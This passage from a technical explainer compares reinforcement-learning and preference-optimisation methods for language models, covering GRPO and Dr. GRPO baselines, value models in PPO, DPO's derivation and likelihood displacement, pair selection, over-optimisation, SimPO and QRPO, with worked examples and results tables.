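The group mean estimates what a perfect value model would predict from the prompt alone. It needs no training and adapts immediately when the policy improves. The mean includes each response's own score, although a baseline shouldn't depend on the response it is used to evaluate. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that, in a group of $G$ responses, this only multiplies the gap between score and baseline by $(G-1)/G$. In the example, the correct response is 0.75 above the mean of all four scores and 1 above the mean of the other three. Every response's gap is multiplied by the same three quarters, so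 the direction of the update doesn't change.

Without a value model, GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit. If a response contains a mistake but corrects it and reaches the right answer, GRPO reinforces the mistake along with the correction. Mistakes are more common in failed responses, so this averages out over many responses, but it adds noise. *GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) points out that the group mean is a good estimate of expected reward only at the start of a response, and becomes less accurate as the response goes on. Its variant of GRPO imitates GAE without a value model by weighting tokens according to their position. The variant beat GRPO by more than 3 points on average across five mathematics benchmarks.

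The policy also learns nothing from a group whose scores are all the same. If it solves a problem with probability $p$, all $G$ responses in the group get the same score with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight responses, that probability is 43% for a problem the policy solves 90% of the time, and 85% for one it solves 2% of the time.

Finally, GRPO needs several scored responses to every prompt, a requirement for which the six-column table has no column. A batch of 128 responses can cover 128 prompts with one response each, or 16 prompts with eight. Training also has to wait for the slowest response in each group, which may be a long wait when the policy is an agent carrying out a task over many steps. And GRPO can't use feedback that arrives for only one response, such as a customer's reaction to the single answer they received. (Quark sidesteps the baseline altogether by sorting responses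 into bins.)

### What Dr. GRPO removes

The two divisions in GRPO's formula change which responses and prompts most influence training. Liu and colleagues argue that neither change is justified.

GRPO's division by $|y_i|$ makes each token in a long response count for less. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 in a 100-token answer and −0.00058 in a 1,000-token one, so training discourages the long answer ten times less per token. Among correct answers, training encourages the short ones more per token. Liu and colleagues suggest that this division causes part of the growth in response length during training, which researchers have often read as a sign of better reasoning. They also checked several popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all of them divide by length, although PPO's formula doesn't.

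Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. For example, suppose one group of eight answers has four correct and another has only one. Without the division, the absolute advantages in the second group sum to 44% of those in the first. With the division, they sum to 66%.

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") drops GRPO's divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The advantage is the response's score $R_i$ minus the group mean, so with scores of 1, 0, 0, 0, the first response gets 0.75 and the others get −0.25. Liu and colleagues report that this change stopped wrong answers from getting longer and longer, and that accuracy held up.

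Dividing by the standard deviation seems to matter less than dividing by length. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a simulation with 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single probability of success. Prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total update under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. With right-or-wrong scores and at most 16 responses in a group, the standard deviation of a group with both right and wrong responses can't fall below 0.24, which limits the distortion. Graded scores have no such minimum, so a group whose scores barely differ can have as much influence as one whose scores differ widely.

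### When does a value model pay for itself?

Most comparisons of PPO and GRPO use a single batch size, and their results differ on which is better. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same objective, so the main difference was how they calculated advantages. PPO generated one response per prompt, and GRPO up to 16.

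The runs covered three kinds of task. In the mathematics task, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote answers of up to 4,096 tokens. In the terminal task, a 4-billion-parameter agent typed commands into a computer for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests checked the result. The two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run, used networks small enough to train hundreds of times.

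For PPO, Wei and colleagues used *VAPO*'s formula for $\lambda$ with three values of $\alpha$. For the first token of a long response, the real score has a weight of almost zero when $\alpha$ is 0.1, about 14% when it is 0.5, and about 51% when it is 1.5, so PPO relies heavily on the value model when $\alpha$ is low. The table gives the average test scores, in percent.

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
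|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
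| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO is ahead with small batches, but its lead disappears as they grow. In mathematics, GRPO overtakes the version of PPO that relies most on the value model and matches the other two versions. In the terminal task, PPO leads by as much as 5.9 points with 512 responses per update, but all three methods are within 0.6 points of each other with 2,048.

Bias and variance explain the pattern. An update is useful to the extent that it points in the direction that would really improve the average score. Wei and colleagues measure this with the cosine of the angle between the two directions, where 1 means perfect agreement, and derive the approximation

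$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

$B$ is the number of responses in the batch. The noise scale $\nu$ measures variance, whose effect shrinks as the batch grows. The alignment $c$ is the cosine that an infinitely large batch would reach, so any bias in the advantages lowers $c$ in a way that a larger batch can't correct.

Suppose, for illustration, that PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000. With 100 responses, PPO's cosine is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. The two cosines are equal at 1,500 responses. By 10,000, PPO's has levelled off at 0.80, while GRPO's has reached 0.95.

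Wei and colleagues tested the formula on the control problems, where they could estimate the true direction from about two million attempts. For the running figure, the formula's predictions had a median error of 0.003. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as attempts lengthened from 5 actions to 200. This fits the training results, in which GRPO needed larger batches to catch up with PPO on longer tasks. With the pendulum, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on the value model at 4 attempts per update when each attempt had 5 actions, at 256 when it had 25, and at 65,536 when it had 200. With the running figure and 200 actions, a version of PPO that relied lightly on the value model was still ahead at the largest batch. Wei and colleagues didn't measure the noise scale for language models, so the explanation there rests on the results following a similar pattern.

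A value model also takes computing time, so scores were compared at equal computing time. In the terminal task, PPO with 128 responses per update used about 91 GPU-hours and scored 33.8. GRPO needed 512 responses per update and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9. The 91 hours exclude about 50 spent training the value model beforehand, which the PPO runs shared. Even with all 50 added, PPO would use less than half as much computing time as GRPO. But with 2,048 responses per update, GRPO matches PPO with 18–29% less computing time.

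These figures are less certain than the mathematics results because each terminal configuration had only one training run. The experiments also used small models and a fixed number of updates. Still, the results explain why earlier comparisons disagreed. Opposite conclusions about the value model can both be correct if one comes from training with a few hundred long agent tasks per update and the other from training with thousands of short mathematics answers.

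### How good are the predictions?

A value model should distinguish good steps in a response from bad ones, which is the main thing the group mean can't do. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested whether value models can do this. The policy completed each of a set of partly finished solutions to mathematics problems 256 times, and the share of correct completions gave a close estimate of the true value at that point.

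The value models accounted for 70–90% of the variation in final scores, which usually suggests that they are well trained. But in the largest model tested, with 7 billion parameters, at most about 65% of the predictions were within 0.05 of the true value. For most of training, when given five possible next steps, the value model picked the best one about as often as random guessing would. The errors also grew towards the end of a solution, possibly because later steps look less like the training data.

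A value model can have a good overall figure and a poor ranking because final scores vary mostly with how hard the problem is and whether the attempt goes wrong early. The model can predict much of this variation while giving nearly the same number throughout a response. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern and names it value flattening. The true chance of success often jumps from one step to the next, while the predictions hardly move. With $\lambda = 1$, a completely flat prediction gives every token in a response the same advantage, which GRPO does without training a value model.

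They trace the problem partly to the training loss. Every token in a response has the same target, the final score $R$. Writing $\bar V$ for the average prediction over the response, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = (R - \bar V)^2 + \operatorname{var}(V_1, \dots, V_T).$$

The last part, the variance of the predictions, penalises any differences between them within the response. For the predictions 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 with a final score of 1, the loss is 0.177, of which 0.042 is this penalty. Predicting 0.633 at all three tokens would lower the loss to 0.134, even if the original predictions were exactly right. With unlimited data, the true values would still give the lowest average loss, so flattening is a failure of training in practice, not an error in the target. The other proposed cause is repetition. Neighbouring tokens share almost all of their preceding text, so training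 on every token makes thousands of nearly identical updates, which tend to pull neighbouring predictions together.

Their remedy, SP³O, trains the value model at only three points in each response (30%, 60% and 90% of the way through), plus a fourth near the end of long responses. The value model still makes predictions at every token. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests and six general reasoning tests after training on mathematics.

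| Model | Tests | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | General reasoning | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | General reasoning | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

Ordinary PPO does no better than GRPO overall, so here the value model is worth including only after the repair. The spacing of the points seems to matter as much as their number. With three points at random positions, the smaller model's mathematics score was 36.6, slightly worse than with ordinary PPO. The gain is much smaller for the larger model, and no one has yet tested the repair on models as large as those that leading developers train.

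Kazemnejad and colleagues instead removed the value model from PPO. Their method, VinePPO, has the policy write nine continuations from each step of a response and uses their average score in place of the value model's prediction. This is practical for text because a program can restart the policy from any point by feeding it the unfinished response. Each round of training took up to twice as long as PPO's with a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a smaller one. But VinePPO needed fewer rounds because its estimates were better, and it reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time with the larger model and one third with the smaller. It also beat GRPO. The method is harder to apply to an agent that has already changed files or sent messages, since restarting from the middle would also mean restoring the agent's environment.

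### Repairing the value model

*VAPO*, an early attempt to make value models work on long chains of reasoning, identifies two main faults in PPO's value model. First, the value model often starts as a copy of the reward model, which has learned to score finished responses and so gives misleading scores for unfinished ones. Second, with $\lambda = 0.95$, the value model learns mostly from its own earlier predictions, because the real score hardly affects the training targets for early tokens.

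*VAPO* therefore trains the value model before policy training starts, using responses from a fixed policy and their real scores, until its error is low. During the main training, the value model learns with $\lambda = 1$, and the policy uses the $\lambda$ that depends on length. With a 32-billion-parameter model, plain PPO scored 5 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and *VAPO* scored 60.4, about 10 points more than DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. The comparison doesn't isolate the value model's effect, because *VAPO* also borrows several techniques from DAPO and adds an imitation loss on correct answers. *VAPO* also generates groups of responses, so its value model doesn't reduce the number of responses per prompt.

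Venkatraman and colleagues improve the value model's predictions by giving the model information that the policy doesn't have, such as the correct answer. This doesn't bias the update as long as the information doesn't depend on the token that the policy is about to choose. It can therefore include a reference solution or the other responses in a group and their scores, but not the verifier's result for the response in progress, which depends on that token.

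They tested this on 4-billion-parameter models. An ordinary value model beat the group mean on a mix of reasoning puzzles, fell slightly behind it on predicting what programs do, and fell well behind on Sudoku. With the extra information, the value model beat the group mean on all three. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where an ordinary value model would more or less have to solve the puzzle to judge whether a move was right. The scores are training rewards, not results on separate tests, and the runs with a value model used more compute.

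Wei and colleagues found that giving the value model the solution helped much less in mathematics. By the last token, the value model given the solution accounted for 97% of the variation in scores, compared with 53% for the one without it. Yet the policies trained with the two value models differed by at most 0.9 points on validation problems and 0.3 points on the average of five tests. Better value predictions therefore don't guarantee a better policy. They may matter more in long tasks like Sudoku, where early mistakes are hard to spot.

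Another proposal from Venkatraman and colleagues, called TETHER, avoids having to choose between the two baselines. It uses the weighted average

$$(1-\rho)\,\bar R_{\text{others}} + \rho\, V_t,$$

where $\bar R_{\text{others}}$ is the mean score of the other responses in the group. (This $\rho$ is a weight and has nothing to do with PPO's ratio.) Training starts with $\rho = 0$, which is the group mean alone, and $\rho$ rises if the value model proves to be the better predictor on earlier batches. TETHER beat the group mean on the reasoning puzzles and on formal proofs, matched it on programs and fell short of it on Sudoku. It always beat the ordinary value model.

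Their experiments also suggest that researchers may have given up on value models too quickly. On the reasoning puzzles, changing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly improved the results. Over 8,192 tokens, this change reduces the real score's weight at the first token to 40%. In its comparison for R1, DeepSeek tested only 0.95 and 1, with nothing in between. In the control problems of Wei and colleagues, which lasted at most 200 steps, setting $\lambda$ to exactly 1 made almost no difference.

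### Training with one response per prompt

Without a group there is no group mean, so the value model is much harder to replace. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, a method that trains on each response as soon as it is finished. SAO was used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

SAO gives the value model much more training beforehand and updates it twice for every policy update. It keeps the value model's attention layers frozen because training them made the model unstable. When an agent's record mixes its own text with output from the computer, SAO skips the computer's output when calculating advantages, since the policy didn't write it.

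Hou and colleagues compared SAO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter model that could run Python code while solving mathematics problems. They also replaced PPO's clipping with a stricter rule that ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated it. The table gives accuracy in percent on two mathematics tests.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 |
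| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 |
| GRPO with the stricter rule | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| SAO, one value-model update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO, attention layers not frozen | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| One response, average of recent scores as baseline | 79.8 | 55.3 |

Most of SAO's improvement over plain GRPO comes from the stricter rule rather than the value model. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and its scores are from just before that. When both methods use the rule, SAO is still about 4 points ahead. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO with the rule scored 27.0%. All these runs used 128 responses per update, the size at which Wei and colleagues found a clear advantage for PPO in the terminal task. GRPO might therefore have closed the gap with larger batches.

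In the last row, the researchers replaced the value model with the average of the eight most recent scores for each prompt, and the language model ended up about where it had started. In a simulation where the preferred writing style changed during training, a similar baseline adapted more slowly than the value model because it still included scores from before the change.

Value models for this kind of training are still difficult to get right. *Li²SAO* (2026) identifies the start of training as the main problem, because an untrained value model produces large errors in the advantages just when the policy begins to depend on them. *SPO++* (2026) lists other approaches, including a frozen general-purpose value model that predicts success from the prompt alone and one that shares its layers with the policy.

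Training may also be possible without either the group or the value model. *FlashREINFORCE* (November 2026) describes a method that generates one response per prompt and updates the policy as responses arrive. It limits the influence of long failed responses, which could otherwise dominate an update, and requires no group size, clipping range or value model. Its developers believe it is the first such method shown to work in long training runs and with large models, even when the responses come from older versions of the policy.

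## Why does DPO need pairs, and what does it gain from them?

In the six-column table, only DPO requires pairwise data. This requirement is stricter than PPO's requirements for a reward model and a value model, which both have substitutes. DPO's loss is defined only for a pair of responses, because its derivation uses the second response to cancel a quantity that nobody can compute.

### From scores to pairs

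DPO starts from the standard objective, which is the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues build on the fact that this objective has an exact solution for each prompt:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the score. It then divides by the normalising constant $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy:

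$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Putting this expression for $r$ back into the objective shows why $\pi^*$ is the best policy. For any policy $\pi$, the objective becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

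Suppose the reference model can give only three responses to "The sky is", and $\beta$ is 0.4.

| Response | Reference probability | Score | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Best policy's probability | $\beta$ × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue." | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9.49 | 0.784 | 0.18 |
| "up." | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.49 | 0.173 | −0.22 |
| "green." | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.042 | −0.62 |

In every row, the last column is 0.72 below the score, and 0.72 is $\beta \log Z(x)$. So anyone who has the best policy and the reference model can recover the scores, apart from this constant. DPO uses this fact by treating the policy in training as the best policy for some unknown set of scores, and adjusting it until those scores agree with people's choices. Researchers call $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ the implicit reward, which we write as $u_\theta(x,y)$.

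Although the constant is easy to compute for three responses, it can't be computed for a real language model because the sum covers every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible responses of just 20 tokens. Estimating the sum from a sample doesn't work either, because a few rare responses with very high scores dominate it. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that with $\beta = 0.1$ and normally distributed scores, a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples.

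Pairs remove the problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it drops out when one score is subtracted from the other. In the table, "blue." beats "green." by 0.8 in the score column and by 0.8 in the last column. Putting the implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss gives DPO's loss:

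$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(u_\theta(x,y_w) - u_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

Both responses must answer the same prompt. A good answer to one prompt and a bad answer to another would have different constants, and the difference would remain in the loss.

With pairs, DPO can minimise its loss directly, much as SFT does, using only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to existing text.

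### The loss depends only on a difference

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the better response by 2 and lowered that of the worse one by 3, both relative to the reference model. The better response is now 7.4 times as likely as before and the worse one a twentieth as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, the gap is 0.5, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, or 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69.

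Each update raises the log-probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, with the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{gap})$. The factor $\sigma(-\text{gap})$ is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.38 in this example. It approaches 1 for pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly by a wide margin and 0 for pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model could degenerate.

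Now suppose the log-ratios are −1 and −6. The gap is still 0.5 and the loss is still 0.47, but the better response is now 37% as likely as before training, and the worse one is about 400 times less likely. Since probabilities sum to 1, other responses must have gained the probability that these two lost. The loss has no term for those other responses, so it doesn't ensure that they are good.

### Likelihood displacement

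*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of preferred responses. The paper describes it as benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

To find out how little it takes to cause displacement, they trained each model on a single prompt with one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement for the model to agree or disagree with. The table shows the preferred word's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten prompts.

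| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

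When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to other spellings of the preferred word, which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words that meant the opposite.

This can happen in a simplified model whose internal state varies along a single direction, from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To favour "No" over "Never", training has to move the state towards agreement, which helps "Yes" even more than "No". A real model has thousands of such directions. What the two responses have in common largely cancels out, and training on the remaining difference can make a response nobody wanted more likely.

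For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the better and the worse response. A higher score means a more similar pair. Within a dataset, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other measures of similarity did not.

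Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the fall, and worked better than the usual remedy of adding an SFT term that directly rewards the preferred response.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that displacement also appears on test data. It too points to the similarity between preferred and rejected responses, which is common because of how developers generate preference data.

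However, a fall in the probability of preferred responses isn't always a bad sign. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO begins. The reference model's distribution then roughly matches those responses, so their average log-ratio of policy to reference probability is approximately $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which can't be positive. Any change to the policy therefore tends to lower their average log-probability, even if it improves the policy. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the quality of the policy's responses first rose and then declined as this average fell. Developers therefore need to check what the model now writes to tell whether the fall is a problem.

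### Where do pairs come from?

In the original design, the reference model writes two responses to each prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers usually reuse public datasets instead, where the responses came from other models. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses so that it resembles the source of the data.

When no one has compared responses, developers often generate several and score them. Li and colleagues did this to test DPO fairly in their toxicity experiment. The base model wrote five answers to each prompt, Perspective API scored them, and the researchers paired the answers whose scores differed most. The code dataset already contained several solutions to each problem, so they paired the solutions whose running times differed most. In both cases, DPO gets a "Yes" under "no reward model" only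 because the scoring was finished before training started.

The recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, works the same way on a larger scale. Several strong models answer 271,000 prompts, GPT-4o scores the answers, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt forms a pair with a lower-scoring one.

Pairs can sometimes be made without a scorer. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) generated every preferred response with one small model and every rejected response with a still smaller one from the same family, such as the 3-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. They didn't check individual pairs, so the smaller model's response must sometimes have been better. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3's average over 11 benchmarks.

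None of these approaches works when the data contain only one response per prompt and nobody can judge new ones, as in Li and colleagues' recommendation task. Each example lists the CDs and records a customer has bought, the next item they bought, and their rating of that item from 1 to 5. To use DPO, the developer has to invent the second response, usually by picking another item from the catalogue and treating it as the worse choice.

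But the customer never rejected that item. They may never have seen it, and they might have liked it more than the one they bought, in which case the pair teaches the policy to avoid a good recommendation. RosePO, a recommendation method based on DPO, did worse than plain SFT in this task, and Li and colleagues blame the invented negatives. Their explanation is plausible but untested, since they didn't run DPO with true negatives for comparison.

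### Which pairs work best?

A developer who can choose the pairs has to decide whether to focus more on finding excellent preferred responses or on making the difference within each pair large. Two studies from 2025 reach different conclusions.

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a large reward model to rank five responses to each prompt from best to worst. They then applied DPO to the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, using different pairs of these responses. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on about 41,600 prompts. In this benchmark, a language model compares the policy's answers with a fixed competitor's, and the win rate is corrected for length. Before DPO, the model's win rate was 12.7%.

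| Preferred response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Improving the preferred response from low to best quality adds 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response from high to worst adds 2.9. In a further test, the preferred responses stayed the same and only the rejected ones changed, and a wider gap in quality added 0.8 to 1.4 points. The pattern is clearest on this chat benchmark. On grade-school mathematics, all seven combinations scored between 78.6% and 80.8%.

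Geng and colleagues show that pairs can help even when both responses are poor. They took a public preference dataset and removed every response written by a model about as strong as the Llama 3 models they wanted to train. SFT on the preferred responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, because it trained the model to imitate weaker ones. DPO on the same data raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

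A second experiment isolated the effect. The goal was to increase the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count but unrelated to quality.

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

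SFT moved the model towards the examples, whereas DPO moved it in the direction from the worse example to the better one. DPO continued far beyond both, until almost every word the model wrote was a heading.

A formula from Pan and colleagues helps to explain this. If the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from the distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

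$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula multiplies a response's weight by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, if the response is twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones. A small but consistent difference can therefore have a large effect. With $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses drawn from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_w$, so the ideal policy imitates the preferred responses.

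Pan and colleagues infer that DPO can't be expected to do much better than its preferred responses. Geng and colleagues' results contradict this as a general rule. They find that once the preferred responses are not much worse than what the model already writes, the size of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses matters most. Much of the disagreement is probably because the two studies tested different situations. Some of Pan and colleagues' preferred responses were much better than the model's own, so the model could gain a lot by imitating them. Geng and colleagues deliberately removed that possibility. Excellent preferred responses seem to be the best option for developers who can get them, but developers without any can still improve a model using pairs of mediocre responses if one is consistently better than the other.

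The rejected response contributes least when it comes from the current policy and the preferred responses stay fixed. When $\beta$ is small, every pair has a weight of about one half, so training lowers the log-probability of the policy's own responses almost evenly. These updates largely cancel because the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over a policy's own responses is zero, which is also why a baseline doesn't bias PPO. This leaves SFT on the preferred responses plus a weak KL penalty. Pan and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment where this form of DPO won 37.6% of comparisons and SFT on the same preferred responses won 35.8%.

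Adding a small share of the policy's own responses to a fixed dataset helped. When 10% of the data had rejected responses from the policy, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Doubling that share brought no further gain. When the preferred responses were low quality, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

The 81 headings are an extreme case of a general problem. Training with DPO for too long makes the responses worse, even though DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes an experiment on summarising Reddit posts with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers used seven values of $\beta$ and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with ones written by people.

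As the policy moved away from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell, following the same curve Gao and colleagues found for PPO. With a weak KL penalty, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. These models are small by current standards, and the larger ones were less prone to the problem, so the experiment can't show how severe it is for today's leading models.

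Correcting for long responses didn't solve the problem, which suggests that the policies weren't only exploiting length. A policy's training loss, and how often its implicit reward ranked a pair correctly, had little or no relation to its win rate. So a developer has to generate responses during training and have a person or a model judge them to know when to stop.

PPO can move the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. DPO can instead move probability to responses that nobody has judged, because its loss depends only on the responses in the pairs. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain only the first two, with one annotator preferring the first and another preferring the second. The loss is lowest when the log-ratios of these two are equal. If the reference model gives them equal probability, a policy that gives each a probability of 0.5 minimizes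 the loss. But a policy that gives each 0.001 and the third response 0.998 has exactly the same loss. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so there are very many such policies.

One remedy is to train in rounds. After each round, the new policy becomes the reference model and writes fresh responses, which a scorer or judge turns into new pairs. Responses that gained probability by accident then appear in the data, and the next round can correct them. Matrenok and colleagues show that $N$ rounds with a given $\beta$ ideally end at the same policy as one round with $\beta/N$. Five rounds at 0.1 can therefore reach the same policy as one round at 0.02, but each changes the policy less, and there are four chances to correct mistakes along the way. Meta trained the Llama 3 models with several rounds of DPO at $\beta = 0.1$.

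In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) ran controlled experiments and found that a key reason this works better than a single offline round is the separate preference model that labels the new pairs. That model may matter more than the fresh responses. A pair records only which response the annotator preferred, not how strongly, whereas a preference model can give the probability that one response is better. Zhang's method, DP3O, first trains a preference model on the fixed dataset and then trains the policy to reproduce what that model has learned. Training stays offline, but it requires the extra model that DPO was designed to avoid.

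### SimPO removes the reference model

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) is a variant of DPO that needs pairs but no reference model. It replaces the log-ratio with the policy's average log-probability per token, so longer responses don't score lower just because they contain more tokens. Unlike DPO's loss, SimPO's doesn't follow from the KL-penalised objective.

The results vary by task. In Li and colleagues' code experiment, SimPO beat DPO by 0.534 to 0.498 on a measure that combines correctness and speed. On LeetCode programming problems, Matrenok and colleagues found that DPO did better, passing 30.2% of the tests on average to SimPO's 22.3%. They suggest that averaging over length suits conversation better than code.

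### QRPO removes the pairs

A method can do without pairs if it handles the normalising constant another way. DRO learns the constant by training a value function alongside the policy. KTO leaves the constant out and uses single responses labelled good or bad. Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), by Matrenok and colleagues, changes the scores so that the constant has a known value.

The constant is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, so it depends only on how their scores are distributed. QRPO replaces each score with a quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response that beats 91% of them gets 0.91. For the reference model's own responses, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 as long as ties are rare, whatever the original scores looked like. The constant is then the same for every prompt:

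$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big).$$

With the constant known, each response has its own target, and training minimises the squared distance from it:

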